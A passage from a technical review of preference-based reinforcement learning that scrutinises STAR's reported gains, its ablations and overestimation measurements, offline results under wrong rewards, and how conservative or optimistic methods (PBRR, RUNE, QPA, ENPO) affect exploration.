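The claimed improvement of 34.8% compares STAR's score of 0.941 with MRN's 0.698. About four fifths of the difference comes from the three Meta-World tasks, where STAR's score is 63% higher than MRN's, compared with 13% higher on the locomotion tasks.

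The method could get a perfect score on Meta-World even if the arm sometimes failed. In the ablation experiments, the full method opened the window 65.0% of the time and completed the sweeping task 81.2% of the time. Even if it always pressed the button, its average success rate across the three tasks would be 82%. Unless the two sets of figures come from different stages of training, SAC must also have failed often on at least one of these tasks.

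The learning curves show 78% confidence intervals, which are about half to two thirds as wide as the usual 95% intervals. With five runs per method, some of the smaller gaps between curves could be due to chance. The gap on Meta-World is probably too large to be due to chance, and STAR also beat the other methods on Walker Walk at every budget from 100 to 1,000 labels.

### Puzzles and building tasks

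The version of the method that uses a graph and discrete actions was tested separately on nine tasks. Six were Sokoban puzzles, in which the agent pushes one or two boxes to target squares on grids from 5×5 to 7×7. The other three were simulated construction tasks from CraftEnv, in which a small vehicle moves blocks and slopes into a given shape. The scripted judge labelled 300 pairs for each one-box puzzle and 1,000 for each of the other tasks.

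Bai and colleagues present these results as learning curves. STAR came close to SAC trained on the true reward on several tasks, while some of the other methods got worse as training went on. On the simplest building task, STAR passed PEBBLE's average performance after 30% of the total samples. They cite this as evidence that STAR needs less feedback, but "samples" here appears to mean environment steps, which take no human time to collect.

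The lower-bound theorem fits the discrete tasks best, because exact states can recur in them. But the published ablations of the regulariser all use continuous control, so the curves for the discrete tasks can't show how much the graph contributes.

### What the ablations separate

An ablation removes one part of a method and trains again. Bai and colleagues did this on three tasks:

| Task | Full STAR | No margin | No policy regulariser | Neither |
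|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (return) | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open (success) | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

Each part helps on every task, with or without the other. The policy regulariser helps more. On Cheetah Run, adding it alone to the bare method gains 118 points, compared with 88 for adding the margin alone. On Window Open, the two parts together add less than the sum of their separate gains, and on Sweep Into they add more. The results table doesn't include the spread between runs, so these interactions may not be reliable.

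The last column is also a fairer baseline than PEBBLE. Bai and colleagues describe STAR's underlying algorithm as TD3, whereas PEBBLE uses SAC. Comparing STAR with PEBBLE therefore changes the algorithm as well as adding the regularisers, a problem the ablations avoid.

The results do not show that the *conservative* part of the regulariser produces its benefit. As derived earlier, the regulariser adds a second critic's values to the actor's objective, along with a possible bonus for randomness. Any extra critic might have helped by averaging out errors. Bai and colleagues could have tested this by replacing the conservative critic with a third ordinary one. They could also have replaced the reference policy with a uniform one, which would leave only the bonus for randomness.

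Even setting ε to 0.01, which gives a target gap of about 4.6, noticeably improved performance, but very large values of ε hurt it. Tasks with few labels did best with a larger ε, which is consistent with the margin preventing overfitting, since a reward model overfits more easily when labels are scarce. In the SEER paper, however, Bai and colleagues described a similar pattern as a difference between simple and complex tasks. The hardest tasks also had the most labels, so these experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

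As direct evidence about the reward model, Bai and colleagues plotted the learned reward r̂ and the true reward over time for Cheetah Run and Window Open. r̂ followed the true reward more closely with the margin than without it. But the plots come from rollouts of a policy trained with STAR, so they only show how well r̂ matches the true reward on that policy's behaviour. An r̂ that wrongly gave low rewards to a better way of opening the window could match the true reward just as closely in these plots.

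### Measuring overestimation in the wrong units

To test whether the critic had become more accurate, Bai and colleagues compared its average value over 10,000 states on Cheetah Run with the discounted return that the current policy earned under the true reward. SURF overestimated by 32%, MRN by 25% and STAR by 7%. The claim that STAR reduces overestimation by 72% comes from comparing it with MRN.

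The critic, however, learns from r̂, and r̂ has its own zero point and scale. Let V with subscript r̂ be the current policy's return under the learned reward and V with subscript r its return under the true reward. The measured gap then has two parts:

$$Q_\theta - V_r = \underbrace{(Q_\theta - V_{\hat r})}_{\text{critic's error}} + \underbrace{(V_{\hat r} - V_r)}_{\text{difference between the rewards}}$$

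Suppose the policy earns a true reward of 0.7 at every step, for a discounted return of 70 with γ = 0.99. If r̂ is 0.875 at each of those steps, an error-free critic will output 87.5, which is a 25% overestimate by this test. If r̂ is 0.75, the apparent overestimate will be 7%. But if r̂ differs from the true reward by the same constant everywhere, the best policy is the same in both cases, because every episode of Cheetah Run lasts 1,000 steps.

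The scale of r̂ can also distort the comparison. STAR's margin limits the reward gaps between segments, and neither SURF nor MRN has this margin. STAR's lower figure may therefore come from the margin changing the scale of r̂, although Bai and colleagues credit the policy regulariser. They reported no value estimates for STAR with only the margin or only the policy regulariser.

The second bracket is a plausible source of the bias, because TD3's paired critics underestimated returns when Zhang and colleagues earlier trained it on a similar running robot with the *true* reward. Much of an overestimate of 25% or more under a learned reward could therefore come from the reward.

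Scoring the same rollouts with r̂ would have isolated the critic's error with almost no extra work. This check would still cover only one task, and an average over 10,000 states can hide errors that cancel out. It also wouldn't show whether the critic ranks actions correctly.

### The offline scores

Offline, STAR learned from human comparisons that Changyeon Kim and colleagues had collected for their Preference Transformer, a reward model that takes earlier steps of a segment into account. The twelve datasets cover a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze), two walking or hopping robots, and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can (Robosuite). Each used between 100 and 1,000 labelled pairs. Average scores were as follows, where "plain reward model" means an ordinary neural network fitted to the comparisons:

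| | AntMaze | Locomotion | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 16.7 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| DTR | 55.9 | 88.7 | 74.3 |
| STAR | 58.7 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| IQL with the true reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

Bai and colleagues claim that STAR improves on the state of the art by an average of 29.7% on the maze and locomotion datasets, but comparing it with any single method in the table doesn't give that figure. DTR, the strongest competitor, scored 55.85 on maze and 88.66 on locomotion, while STAR scored 58.67 and 91.52. STAR's improvement over DTR is 5.0% on maze and 3.2% on locomotion, or 3.9% on the combined average. Its combined improvement is 12.9% over the Preference Transformer and 56.7% over Inverse Preference Learning.

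STAR scored higher than DTR on all eight of these datasets, which is some evidence that it performs better, but most of the gaps are small compared with the reported variation. On one hopper dataset, STAR leads by 5.6 points, while DTR's standard deviation is 27.2. On Robosuite, Inverse Preference Learning has the highest average because it did better at moving the can.

All twelve averages and standard deviations in the STAR paper match those in the earlier SEER paper by Bai and colleagues to the last digit. The SEER paper describes them as averages over 15 runs, and the STAR paper as averages over 15 episodes, but 15 episodes of one trained policy would not show how much the results vary between training runs. The general settings also differ, with a regulariser weight of 6 in one paper and 0.1 in the other, although neither paper specifies which weight the offline experiments used. The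 two papers therefore provide only one set of offline evidence, from a single research group.

Bai and colleagues ran no offline ablation, so it is also unclear which part of the method produced these scores. Offline, STAR extracts its policy by advantage-weighted regression, which keeps the policy close to the data even without a conservative estimate or KL penalty. STAR's locomotion average also exceeds that of IQL trained on the true reward, so at least some of its score must come from differences other than a better r̂.

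### Scripted and human judges

The scripted judge makes the online experiments repeatable, but it also removes several difficulties of learning from people. It never makes a mistake, its preferences never change, and it always compares summed rewards, as the reward model assumes. With ε = 0.05, STAR's loss treats each clear choice as having a 5% chance of being wrong. Because the judge is never wrong, the benefit has to come from preventing overconfidence. These experiments don't test whether the same margin works as well with people, who do make mistakes.

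The offline labels came from a person who had experience with robotic tasks and knew the goal of each task. The annotator watched three-second clips and chose the one that came closer to achieving the goal, or neither. This feedback is cleaner than feedback from people with vague or conflicting wishes. Bai and colleagues also scored the resulting policies by the benchmark's reward or success rate, so even with human labels, they did not test whether people preferred the trained agents' behaviour.

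In one last experiment, people did choose the goals. With 50 human queries for each skill and no hand-written rewards, STAR taught a walker to march with a lowered centre of gravity, a cheetah to prowl and to make a high jump, and a hopper to do a backflip. Bai and colleagues present the skills in pictures and videos, without success rates or a count of failed attempts. They did not try to teach the same skills without the regulariser, so the demonstrations show that the complete system can learn such behaviour from 50 answers, but not that the conservative estimate made this possible.

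### Good policies from wrong rewards

A high offline score is not good evidence that a reward is correct, because agents often score well with wrong rewards too. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in standard offline datasets with zero or with the dataset's average reward. On many of the datasets, the agents did about as well as with the true rewards, or better.

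Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect on a large scale. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms: IQL, CQL, the Decision Transformer, and two others, ATAC and PSPI, whose pessimism comes with formal guarantees. Besides the true reward, they used three wrong ones:

- zero for every step
- a random number between 0 and 1 for every step
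- the negative of the true reward

The locomotion tests used 15 datasets for three simulated robots. For the hopper and the walker, Li and colleagues also deleted the last step of every run that ended in a fall before they trained on a wrong reward. They then repeated the true-reward training without those steps, to see how much the deletion mattered by itself. Some of the results, as normalised scores averaged over ten training runs, were:

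| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behaviour, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium behaviour, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium behaviour, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, mixed behaviour, CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium behaviour, CQL | 57.2 | – | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
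| HalfCheetah, random behaviour, CQL | 30.7 | – | 1.0 | −1.4 | −5.4 |

The most striking case is ATAC on the medium hopper data. Training on the negative of the true reward, which penalises moving forward and staying upright, produced a policy that scored 91.5, compared with 44.3 for the recorded behaviour and 53.3 for plain imitation of it. The policy's episodes lasted 998 steps on average out of a possible 1,000, compared with 457 in the data.

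Deleting the falls had a large effect by itself. ATAC's improvement from 5.6 to 30.5 on the random hopper data is much less striking given that it reached 18.8 with the true reward and the same deletion. The deletion can also make a method seem more sensitive to the reward than it is. CQL failed with all three wrong rewards on the mixed hopper data, but it also failed with the true reward once the falls were deleted, so these failures are little evidence of sensitivity to the reward. The HalfCheetah results are easier to interpret because that robot's episodes never end early, and there the true reward clearly helped.

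Li and colleagues also chose the algorithms' settings separately for each dataset and reward, by comparing scores under the true reward from a few trial runs. They tried up to four combinations for most of the algorithms. This tuning gave even the agents trained on wrong rewards some information about the true task. That information can hardly explain why a policy would ignore a negated reward altogether, but someone without access to the true reward could not have tuned the agents this way.

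### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain these results by a combination of pessimistic algorithms and biased data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm gives very low values to anything that leads out of the data. It therefore behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem with whatever reward r̃ it receives:

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0,\qquad c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the data do not contain } (s,a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

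The constraint allows only policies that never leave the data. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the data is also good at the task, the reward hardly matters, and they call the data positively biased.

In a hopping robot, for example, this can override a reward that favours falling. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, so that hopping for ever has a return of −100. Falling after 50 steps has a return of −39.5 if the episode ends there, so an ordinary agent would fall as soon as it could.

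With the recorded falls deleted, the data contain nothing beyond that point. ATAC's settings let values drop as low as −200 in this case. If pessimism pushes the value of the unknown future down to this limit, falling after 50 steps is worth about −39.5 − 0.605 × 200, or −160, so the agent keeps hopping even though every hop earns a negative reward.

The bias in the hopper data comes from the length of the runs. A run stops when the robot falls, so long runs are successful, and in the medium dataset the score is almost proportional to the length. Data from a near-perfect expert have a different bias, because an agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Datasets that mix many kinds of behaviour contain several ways to survive, some of them bad, and agents trained on them generally needed the true reward to do well.

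Li and colleagues prove that training on any reward in a class gives a nearly optimal policy if the data cover the best policy and are positively biased for that class, and the algorithm is pessimistic enough. The gap from optimal shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The proof does not account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that survives, and Li and colleagues stress that many datasets lack the necessary bias.

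Li and colleagues found the same contrast in robot-arm tasks. They built the datasets themselves from 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs with added noise. Policies trained with CQL opened a window 83% of the time with the true reward, and 82%, 92% and 83% with the zero, random and negative rewards. They opened a door 82% of the time with the true reward, but at most 12% with a wrong one. These datasets marked success as the end of a run. Li and colleagues say that without this mark all runs would have equal length and the data would generally not be positively biased.

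### How STAR's results could hide a wrong reward

STAR's online results are less vulnerable to this problem because an online agent keeps collecting data and can leave any region it has seen. The running and walking tasks also have fixed-length episodes.

Offline, the danger for STAR differs slightly from the one in ATAC. STAR's conservative estimate ignores untried actions rather than assigning them a low value. If the reward is zero everywhere, both critics can settle at zero, which makes every advantage zero, and the policy then weights all recorded actions equally. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the work by Shin and colleagues, notes that advantage-weighted regression in general reduces to imitation when the reward is zero. A STAR agent that had learned nothing about people's preferences would therefore still copy its data, and would score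 well wherever the data are good.

The scores suggest that datasets differ greatly in how much the choice of reward model affects the result. On the walker data that are half expert behaviour, all seven methods in Bai and colleagues' table scored between 107.8 and 110.1, including those trained on the true reward, so a score of 110 there is no evidence that an agent learned a good reward. On the mixed hopper data, the plain reward model scored 11.6 and the Preference Transformer 84.5. The choice of reward model evidently mattered there, which makes STAR's score of 85.3 more informative.

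A direct test would keep the data, the algorithm and its settings the same and change only the answers to the comparisons. One agent would learn from the real answers, another from the same answers reversed, and a third from a reward of zero. If the preferences drive the policy, reversing them should make the agent much worse at the original task. If all three agents do equally well, the data and the pessimism are doing the work. Writing J for the true return that each reward leads to, the share of the possible improvement that the learned reward achieves is

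$$\frac{J_{\hat r}-J_{\text{wrong}}}{J_{r}-J_{\text{wrong}}}$$

With CQL on the medium HalfCheetah data, training with the true reward scores 57.2 and training with the best wrong reward scores 43.5. A learned reward that led to a score of 54 would recover about 77% of the difference. With ATAC on the medium hopper data, the wrong rewards do better than the true one, so this percentage is meaningless and the dataset cannot show whether an agent learned the preferences. The OPRIDE experiments also included a wrong-reward control, and found some tasks that can show this and some that cannot.

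A fair test would require researchers to choose the settings without looking at true returns, for example by how well r̂ predicts comparisons held back from training. It would also require tasks that the recorded behaviour does not already solve. Shin and colleagues give a good example. In their recorded data, a simulated point robot moves between random places in a maze, and a person wants it to circle the maze anticlockwise. No recorded segment contains a full circle, so imitation alone would not produce one. Their agent learned to circle from a small number of human comparisons.

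## When caution stops the agent from trying better behaviour

A cautious agent may never find out that people would have preferred something it has not tried. For a method that holds the policy near values computed from recorded experience, the argument runs as follows:

1. The conservative estimate leaves out actions the agent has never tried.
2. The regulariser holds the policy close to the actions that this estimate favours.
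3. The agent therefore keeps repeating actions like those in its buffer.
4. People compare only recorded segments, so nobody judges the missing actions.
5. Without new experience or new comparisons, nothing corrects the estimate.

Every step of the argument holds in offline training, because the buffer is fixed, the policy imitates recorded actions, and nobody answers new preference queries. In online training, some of the steps do not hold for SEER and STAR.

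### How far the argument applies to SEER and STAR

In the two-state task, SEER's discrete penalty compares only tried actions. It leaves the main critic's value of 0.9 for the untried action v unchanged, so a greedy agent that reaches s1 will try v.

However, a penalty that is never applied to v can still keep the agent from reaching s1 and trying v, by lowering the estimated value of the route there. Suppose action L gives a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The main critic's estimate for M, the route to s1, is 0.81, and an agent using that estimate alone would choose M, but the conservative estimate for M is only 0.45. Balancing the two parts of the loss with SEER's weight of 6 gives M a value of 0.68 and L a value of 0.73, so the greedy agent picks L and never reaches s1. With STAR's weight of 0.1, the values are 0.80 and 0.61, and the agent picks M.

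In the continuous method, the outcome depends on whatever the cautious critic predicts about v when the weight is 6, but mostly on the main critic when the weight is 0.1.

Agents also act partly at random. DQN, the algorithm that SEER's discrete version is built on, usually takes a random action on a small share of steps. If that share is 5% and s1 offers only u and v, an agent that prefers u will still try v on 2.5% of its visits, and has a 92% chance of trying it at least once in 100 visits. Random actions are much less likely to produce a long sequence. If a better behaviour needs ten particular actions in a row, each chosen from four options, the chance of producing it by random choices alone, with the same 5% share, is about 1 in 10¹⁹.

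For continuous actions, TD3 adds noise to the actor's output. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the better action lies 0.5 away in one direction, only about one attempt in 3.5 million reaches it. The agent can still reach the better action in small steps if each step looks like an improvement. It will probably fail when the actions in between are worse, as with a jump that is useless until it is high enough.

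SEER and STAR also keep PEBBLE's initial exploration phase. This widens the range of experience in the replay buffer, but Bai and colleagues say that a replay buffer covers only a tiny part of the possible states and actions.

The STAR results suggest that the policy regulariser did not greatly limit exploration on the tasks tested. Bai and colleagues taught simulated robots a backflip and a high jump from 50 comparisons each. The initial exploration is unlikely to have contained a complete backflip, so the agent probably discovered it later in training. When they removed the regulariser, scores fell on all three tasks. If it had mainly stopped agents from finding better behaviour, removing it should have raised scores. A direct test would measure how much new behaviour the agent tries with and without the regulariser.

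### Two worlds with the same data

Return to the original task, where L pays 0.4, and suppose that v is worth either 0.9 or −0.9 to the person:

| | v is worth 0.9 | v is worth −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of M if the agent then takes u | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value of M if the agent then takes v | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Effect of avoiding v | loses 0.36 | saves 1.26 |

The buffer contains no record of v, so it is identical in both cases. The agent therefore cannot work out from the recorded data which case it is in, whether or not its method is cautious.

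Whether one trial is worthwhile depends on how often the agent can use what it learns. Let p be the probability that v is good and n the number of episodes left, and suppose that one trial settles the question. The expected gain from trying v is then

$$0.36\,n\,p - 1.26\,(1-p)$$

With one episode left, the trial is worthwhile only if p exceeds 78%. The threshold falls to 26% with ten episodes left and to about 3% with a hundred. An agent with many episodes left should therefore try even unpromising actions, as long as a bad outcome ruins only one episode. If a bad v also broke the robot and made the other 99 episodes worthless, the loss from a failed trial would be 1.26 + 99 × 0.45, or about 45.8, and the threshold would rise to 56%.

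In preference-based learning, one trial doesn't settle whether v is good, because the agent sees where v leads but not how much a person values it. Suppose r̂ predicts 0.9 for v but the person's reward is −0.9. After one trial, v joins the list of tried actions, the conservative estimate of M rises to 0.81, and the reference policy favours M too. The regulariser then holds the agent close to behaviour that people dislike, until someone compares a clip of it with another. The agent can also make the opposite mistake. If r̂ predicts −0.9 for an action people would like, then even without any objection from a person, the agent may try it once and drop it.

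It takes more than one question to find out from people whether v is good. Suppose they compare the route through v with the route through u. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer v about 60% of the time if it is worth 0.9 and 20% of the time if it is worth −0.9. An answer in favour of v triples the odds that v is good, and an answer against it halves them. If v is good and the odds start even, it takes about eight answers on average to reach odds of 19 to 1 that it is.

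### A learned reward that stopped exploration

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes an agent that stopped exploring even though it had no conservative critic. The paper's method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a hand-written reward that may be wrong and learns a correction, g, from comparisons. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the corrected reward, and a labeller then compares that policy's runs with those of a fixed reference policy.

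One task is a small grid in which a robot has 100 steps to water tomatoes by visiting them. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The hand-written reward also gives the robot points for standing on a sprinkler square, from which all the tomatoes look watered, so an agent trained on it goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The reference policy waters only three of the tomatoes. In each round, a program uses the true reward to label 361 pairs of runs, with some random errors.

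In the early rounds, the labels usually favoured the reference policy's runs. A reward model can fit such labels either by lowering the reward for the agent's steps or by raising the reward for the reference policy's steps. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the reward model gave high rewards to the reference policy's steps. The agent learned to visit the same three tomatoes and ignored those on the right-hand side of the grid.

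A choice between four options shows how this happens. The hand-written reward overrates option A, the reference policy always takes C, and D is best. The labeller prefers C to A:

| Option | True reward | Hand-written reward | After the ordinary loss | After PBRR's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (reference) | 2 | 2 | 4.1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

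In both columns of corrected rewards, C is 1.2 higher than A. The ordinary loss raises C and lowers A by the same amount, which puts C above D. The agent then chooses C, as the reference policy does, so no later comparison includes D. PBRR's loss lowers only A, so D stays above C and the agent chooses D next.

PBRR achieves this by adding two penalties to the ordinary loss. Write g(τ) for the correction summed over a run τ, D⁺ for the pairs that the hand-written reward already ranked correctly, and D⁻ for the other pairs:

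$$\mathcal{L}(g)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

The penalty on D⁺ discourages any change to the reward where it was already right. The penalty on D⁻ discourages raising the preferred run's reward, so the loss mostly lowers the rejected run's reward. Behaviour that nobody has compared keeps its original reward, which is often high enough to make the agent try it.

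The remedy can also miss the best behaviour. If B were truly worth 6, the agent would still settle on D. The labeller would prefer D to C, the reward would already rank them that way, and nothing would lead the agent to try B. A hand-written reward that gives the best behaviour a high value therefore helps, but PBRR does not require one. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from rewards that undervalued good behaviour, PBRR still did better than the other methods of repairing a reward, although in the tomato task it needed more comparisons than before to get close to the best possible return. When they started from a random reward in that task, the agent did not get close.

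The tests of PBRR also covered simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for a simulated patient and motorway traffic. In all four environments, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, and replacing its loss with the ordinary one gave lower and less stable returns. In a later check with nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative at some stage of training in every environment except traffic.

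Some of the alternatives penalised the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is closer to what SEER does. These methods did worse than PBRR, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that staying near a poor reference limits how good a policy can become. But updating the reference to match the agent's latest policy did not improve performance much, so the fixed reference was probably not the only obstacle.

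The regulariser in these experiments restored exploration. A regulariser's effect on exploration depends on whether it lowers values that the comparisons contradict or raises those of familiar behaviour. SEER's discrete penalty did both in the original example, lowering M and raising L from 0.40 to 0.53. The tomato experiment is good evidence that inflating the values of familiar behaviour can end exploration, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues only suspect that this happened in their more complicated tasks.

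### Acting on the best that could be true

An optimistic agent treats uncertainty as a reason to try something. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, turned this principle into an algorithm for preference-based learning, called Preference-based Optimistic Planning. In each episode, it goes through four steps:

1. It fits models of the environment's transitions and of people's preferences to everything recorded so far.
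2. It keeps all models that fit the data almost as well as the best one.
3. It keeps all policies that could still be close to the best under those models.
4. It runs the two remaining policies that would teach it most, and asks a person which run was better.

FREEHAND, the pessimistic method described earlier, and the optimistic algorithm both begin with a set of models that fit the data, but they use it differently. In the bell example, one plausible reward gave the fast swing a return of 4 and the route from above a return of 2, while the other gave them 10 and 12. FREEHAND rejects the swing because it might be the worst route, whereas the optimistic algorithm keeps it because it might be the best. The optimistic algorithm discards the sideways route, which is worse than the route from above under both rewards. It then runs the swing and the route from above and asks a person to compare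 them. The person prefers the swing with probability 0.88 under one reward and 0.12 under the other, so a single answer changes the odds between the two rewards by a factor of about seven.

Chen and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret. Write T(π\*, π) for the probability that a person prefers a run of the best policy π\* to a run of π. Over K episodes with two policies each, the regret is

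$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(T(\pi^*,\pi_{k,i})-\tfrac12\Big)$$

They prove that, with high probability, it grows no faster than

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\tilde O\big(\mathrm{poly}(dH)\sqrt{K}\big)$$

where H is the length of an episode, d measures how complicated the candidate models are, and the notation hides logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore falls roughly as 1/√K, and halving it takes about four times as many episodes. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound for linear models that nearly matches, so no algorithm can do much better there. SEER and STAR have no comparable guarantee that the agent eventually finds the behaviour people like best.

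The theorem assumes that the candidate models include the true ones, and that some policy is preferred to every other at least half the time. Regret is also a poor measure of danger. A probability cannot exceed 1, so each run adds at most 0.5 to the regret, whether the robot was slow or knocked the bell off the table. A √K bound therefore allows many ruinous runs early in training.

More recently, *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* also proved a bound that grows with the square root of the number of episodes under general function approximation, using a form of Q-learning based on comparisons of whole trajectories.

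RUNE, which Xinran Liang and colleagues published in 2022, applies optimism with less computation. It trains several reward models and adds a bonus wherever they disagree. Suppose three models score v at 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5. Their mean of 0.2 is below u's 0.5, but if the bonus equals their standard deviation of 0.57, v scores 0.77 and the agent tries it. SEER and STAR already train three reward models, so they could compute this bonus with almost no extra computation. They use uncertainty to choose which questions to ask people, who can only answer questions about behaviour the agent has already produced.

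Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added such a bonus to a standard preference-learning method and reduced it to zero by the time half the comparisons had been used. PBRR still did better early in training, except in the traffic task, where the two methods were level after the first batch of comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the bonus works badly when most unfamiliar states are bad. There are many ways to give a simulated patient the wrong dose of insulin, and the agent learns little about good treatment from visiting those states.

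### Rare responses from language models

Training a language model online can create the same closed loop. The model writes responses, people compare them, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. People almost never get to compare a response that the model is very unlikely to write.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove how severe this can be. They study INPO, which repeatedly samples from its latest policy and looks for one that no other policy beats, after allowing for a KL penalty of weight β towards the initial model. In a problem they construct, INPO stays a constant distance from the solution with probability at least 1 − δ for as long as

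$$4n(T+1)\;\le\;\delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

where T is the number of rounds and n the number of samples in each. With β = 0.01 and n = 100, INPO has at least a 90% chance of making no real progress in 18 million rounds.

The problem gets worse as the penalty weight β gets smaller. Suppose the best response has a probability of only e^(−1/(4β)) under the initial model. Switching to it completely incurs a KL penalty of β × 1/(4β), or 0.25, whatever β is. If people almost always prefer it, the win rate against the old policy rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, which more than offsets the penalty. The best policy therefore uses the response, but sampling is unlikely to produce it for about e^(1/(4β)) attempts. A much stronger penalty would remove the difficulty only by making the response no longer worth adopting, so the theoretical guarantee would improve but people would get a worse answer.

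XPO (2025) deals with rare responses by adding a term for optimism to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. As Nan and colleagues describe it, XPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(y'_i\mid x_i)$$

where each y′ is a response that the initial model wrote to the prompt x. Lowering the probability of the initial model's usual responses leaves more probability for others. In effect, the extra term rewards a KL divergence from the initial model, the reverse of a pull towards it, while the DPO part limits how far the comparisons allow the policy to go.

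Nan and colleagues separate caution from exploration. Their method, ENPO, adds a term that makes the main policy's updates more cautious, and trains a second policy to produce responses that reveal what the main one has not learned. They prove that this removes the exponential dependence on 1/β. A simplified version, which they used to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, consistently beat the other methods they tested on several benchmarks. A robot could also use two policies, though the exploring policy would have to act in the real world or in a simulator.

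In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall of greedy policies, which follow the current estimates without a separate mechanism for exploration. Nan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that simple updates can be statistically efficient. The result need not conflict with analyses that find such a mechanism necessary, because a method can be efficient at a moderate β and still fail as β becomes very small.

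Optimistic methods also have to choose which comparisons to request. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) identifies a drawback in the comparisons that existing optimistic methods tend to collect. Evidence from robotics suggests that exploring far from the agent's current behaviour can waste people's answers.

### Asking about what the agent does now

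In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that elaborate ways of choosing comparisons often do little better than choosing at random. They attribute this to the chosen segments no longer resembling what the agent does. If a robot is learning to grasp a block, a comparison about a very different situation may improve the reward model overall without helping the robot grasp it.

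In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a square ten units wide to reach a goal. PEBBLE trained it using preferences between segments chosen at random, by disagreement among the reward models, or from the agent's most recent behaviour. The first two rules, which are the usual ones, mostly picked segments from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent behaviour produced markedly better learning. The reward learned this way differed from the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly and guided the agent better.

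The resulting method, QPA, makes two small changes. It chooses comparisons only from recent trajectories, and it trains the critic and actor on batches that mix recent experience with samples from the whole buffer. Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the compared segments from the whole buffer, hoping to find better regions, but this reduced performance on simulated locomotion.

This is a good argument against using scarce labels on old behaviour, and it counts against the uncertainty-based selection in SEER and STAR if those methods search the whole buffer. It is weaker evidence against exploration, because Hu and colleagues tested only queries about old clips. The buffer contains mostly what earlier policies did, and it cannot include a better behaviour that no policy has tried.

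An agent can also get stuck if preferences are collected only on runs of its current policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a method that does this in the tomato task. The agent's runs all headed for the sprinkler, and the labels favoured those that passed more tomatoes on the way. The method raised the reward for those few tomatoes, which made the agent even less likely to visit the top half of the grid. When the researchers replaced half of PBRR's comparisons with pairs of the agent's own runs, early performance fell in the tomato and pandemic tasks, although this version eventually did better than the original in the pandemic task.

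Exploration and comparisons of recent behaviour can work together. If an agent tries v because its main critic or a bonus favours it, QPA is likely to show v to a person soon, because it selects recent behaviour. This matters most when r̂ is wrong about v, since the agent may otherwise keep repeating v. Combining recent comparisons with a strong restraint is riskier because people then see only behaviour the restraint allows.

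### A floor under the pessimistic values

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), introduced in 2023, keeps the penalty of Conservative Q-Learning but limits how far it can lower a value. Song, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Hume*, who use it to train a robot, write the penalty as

$$\mathcal{R}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,Q^\mu(s,a)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

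where Q^μ is the value of past behaviour. Once Q falls below Q^μ, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty.

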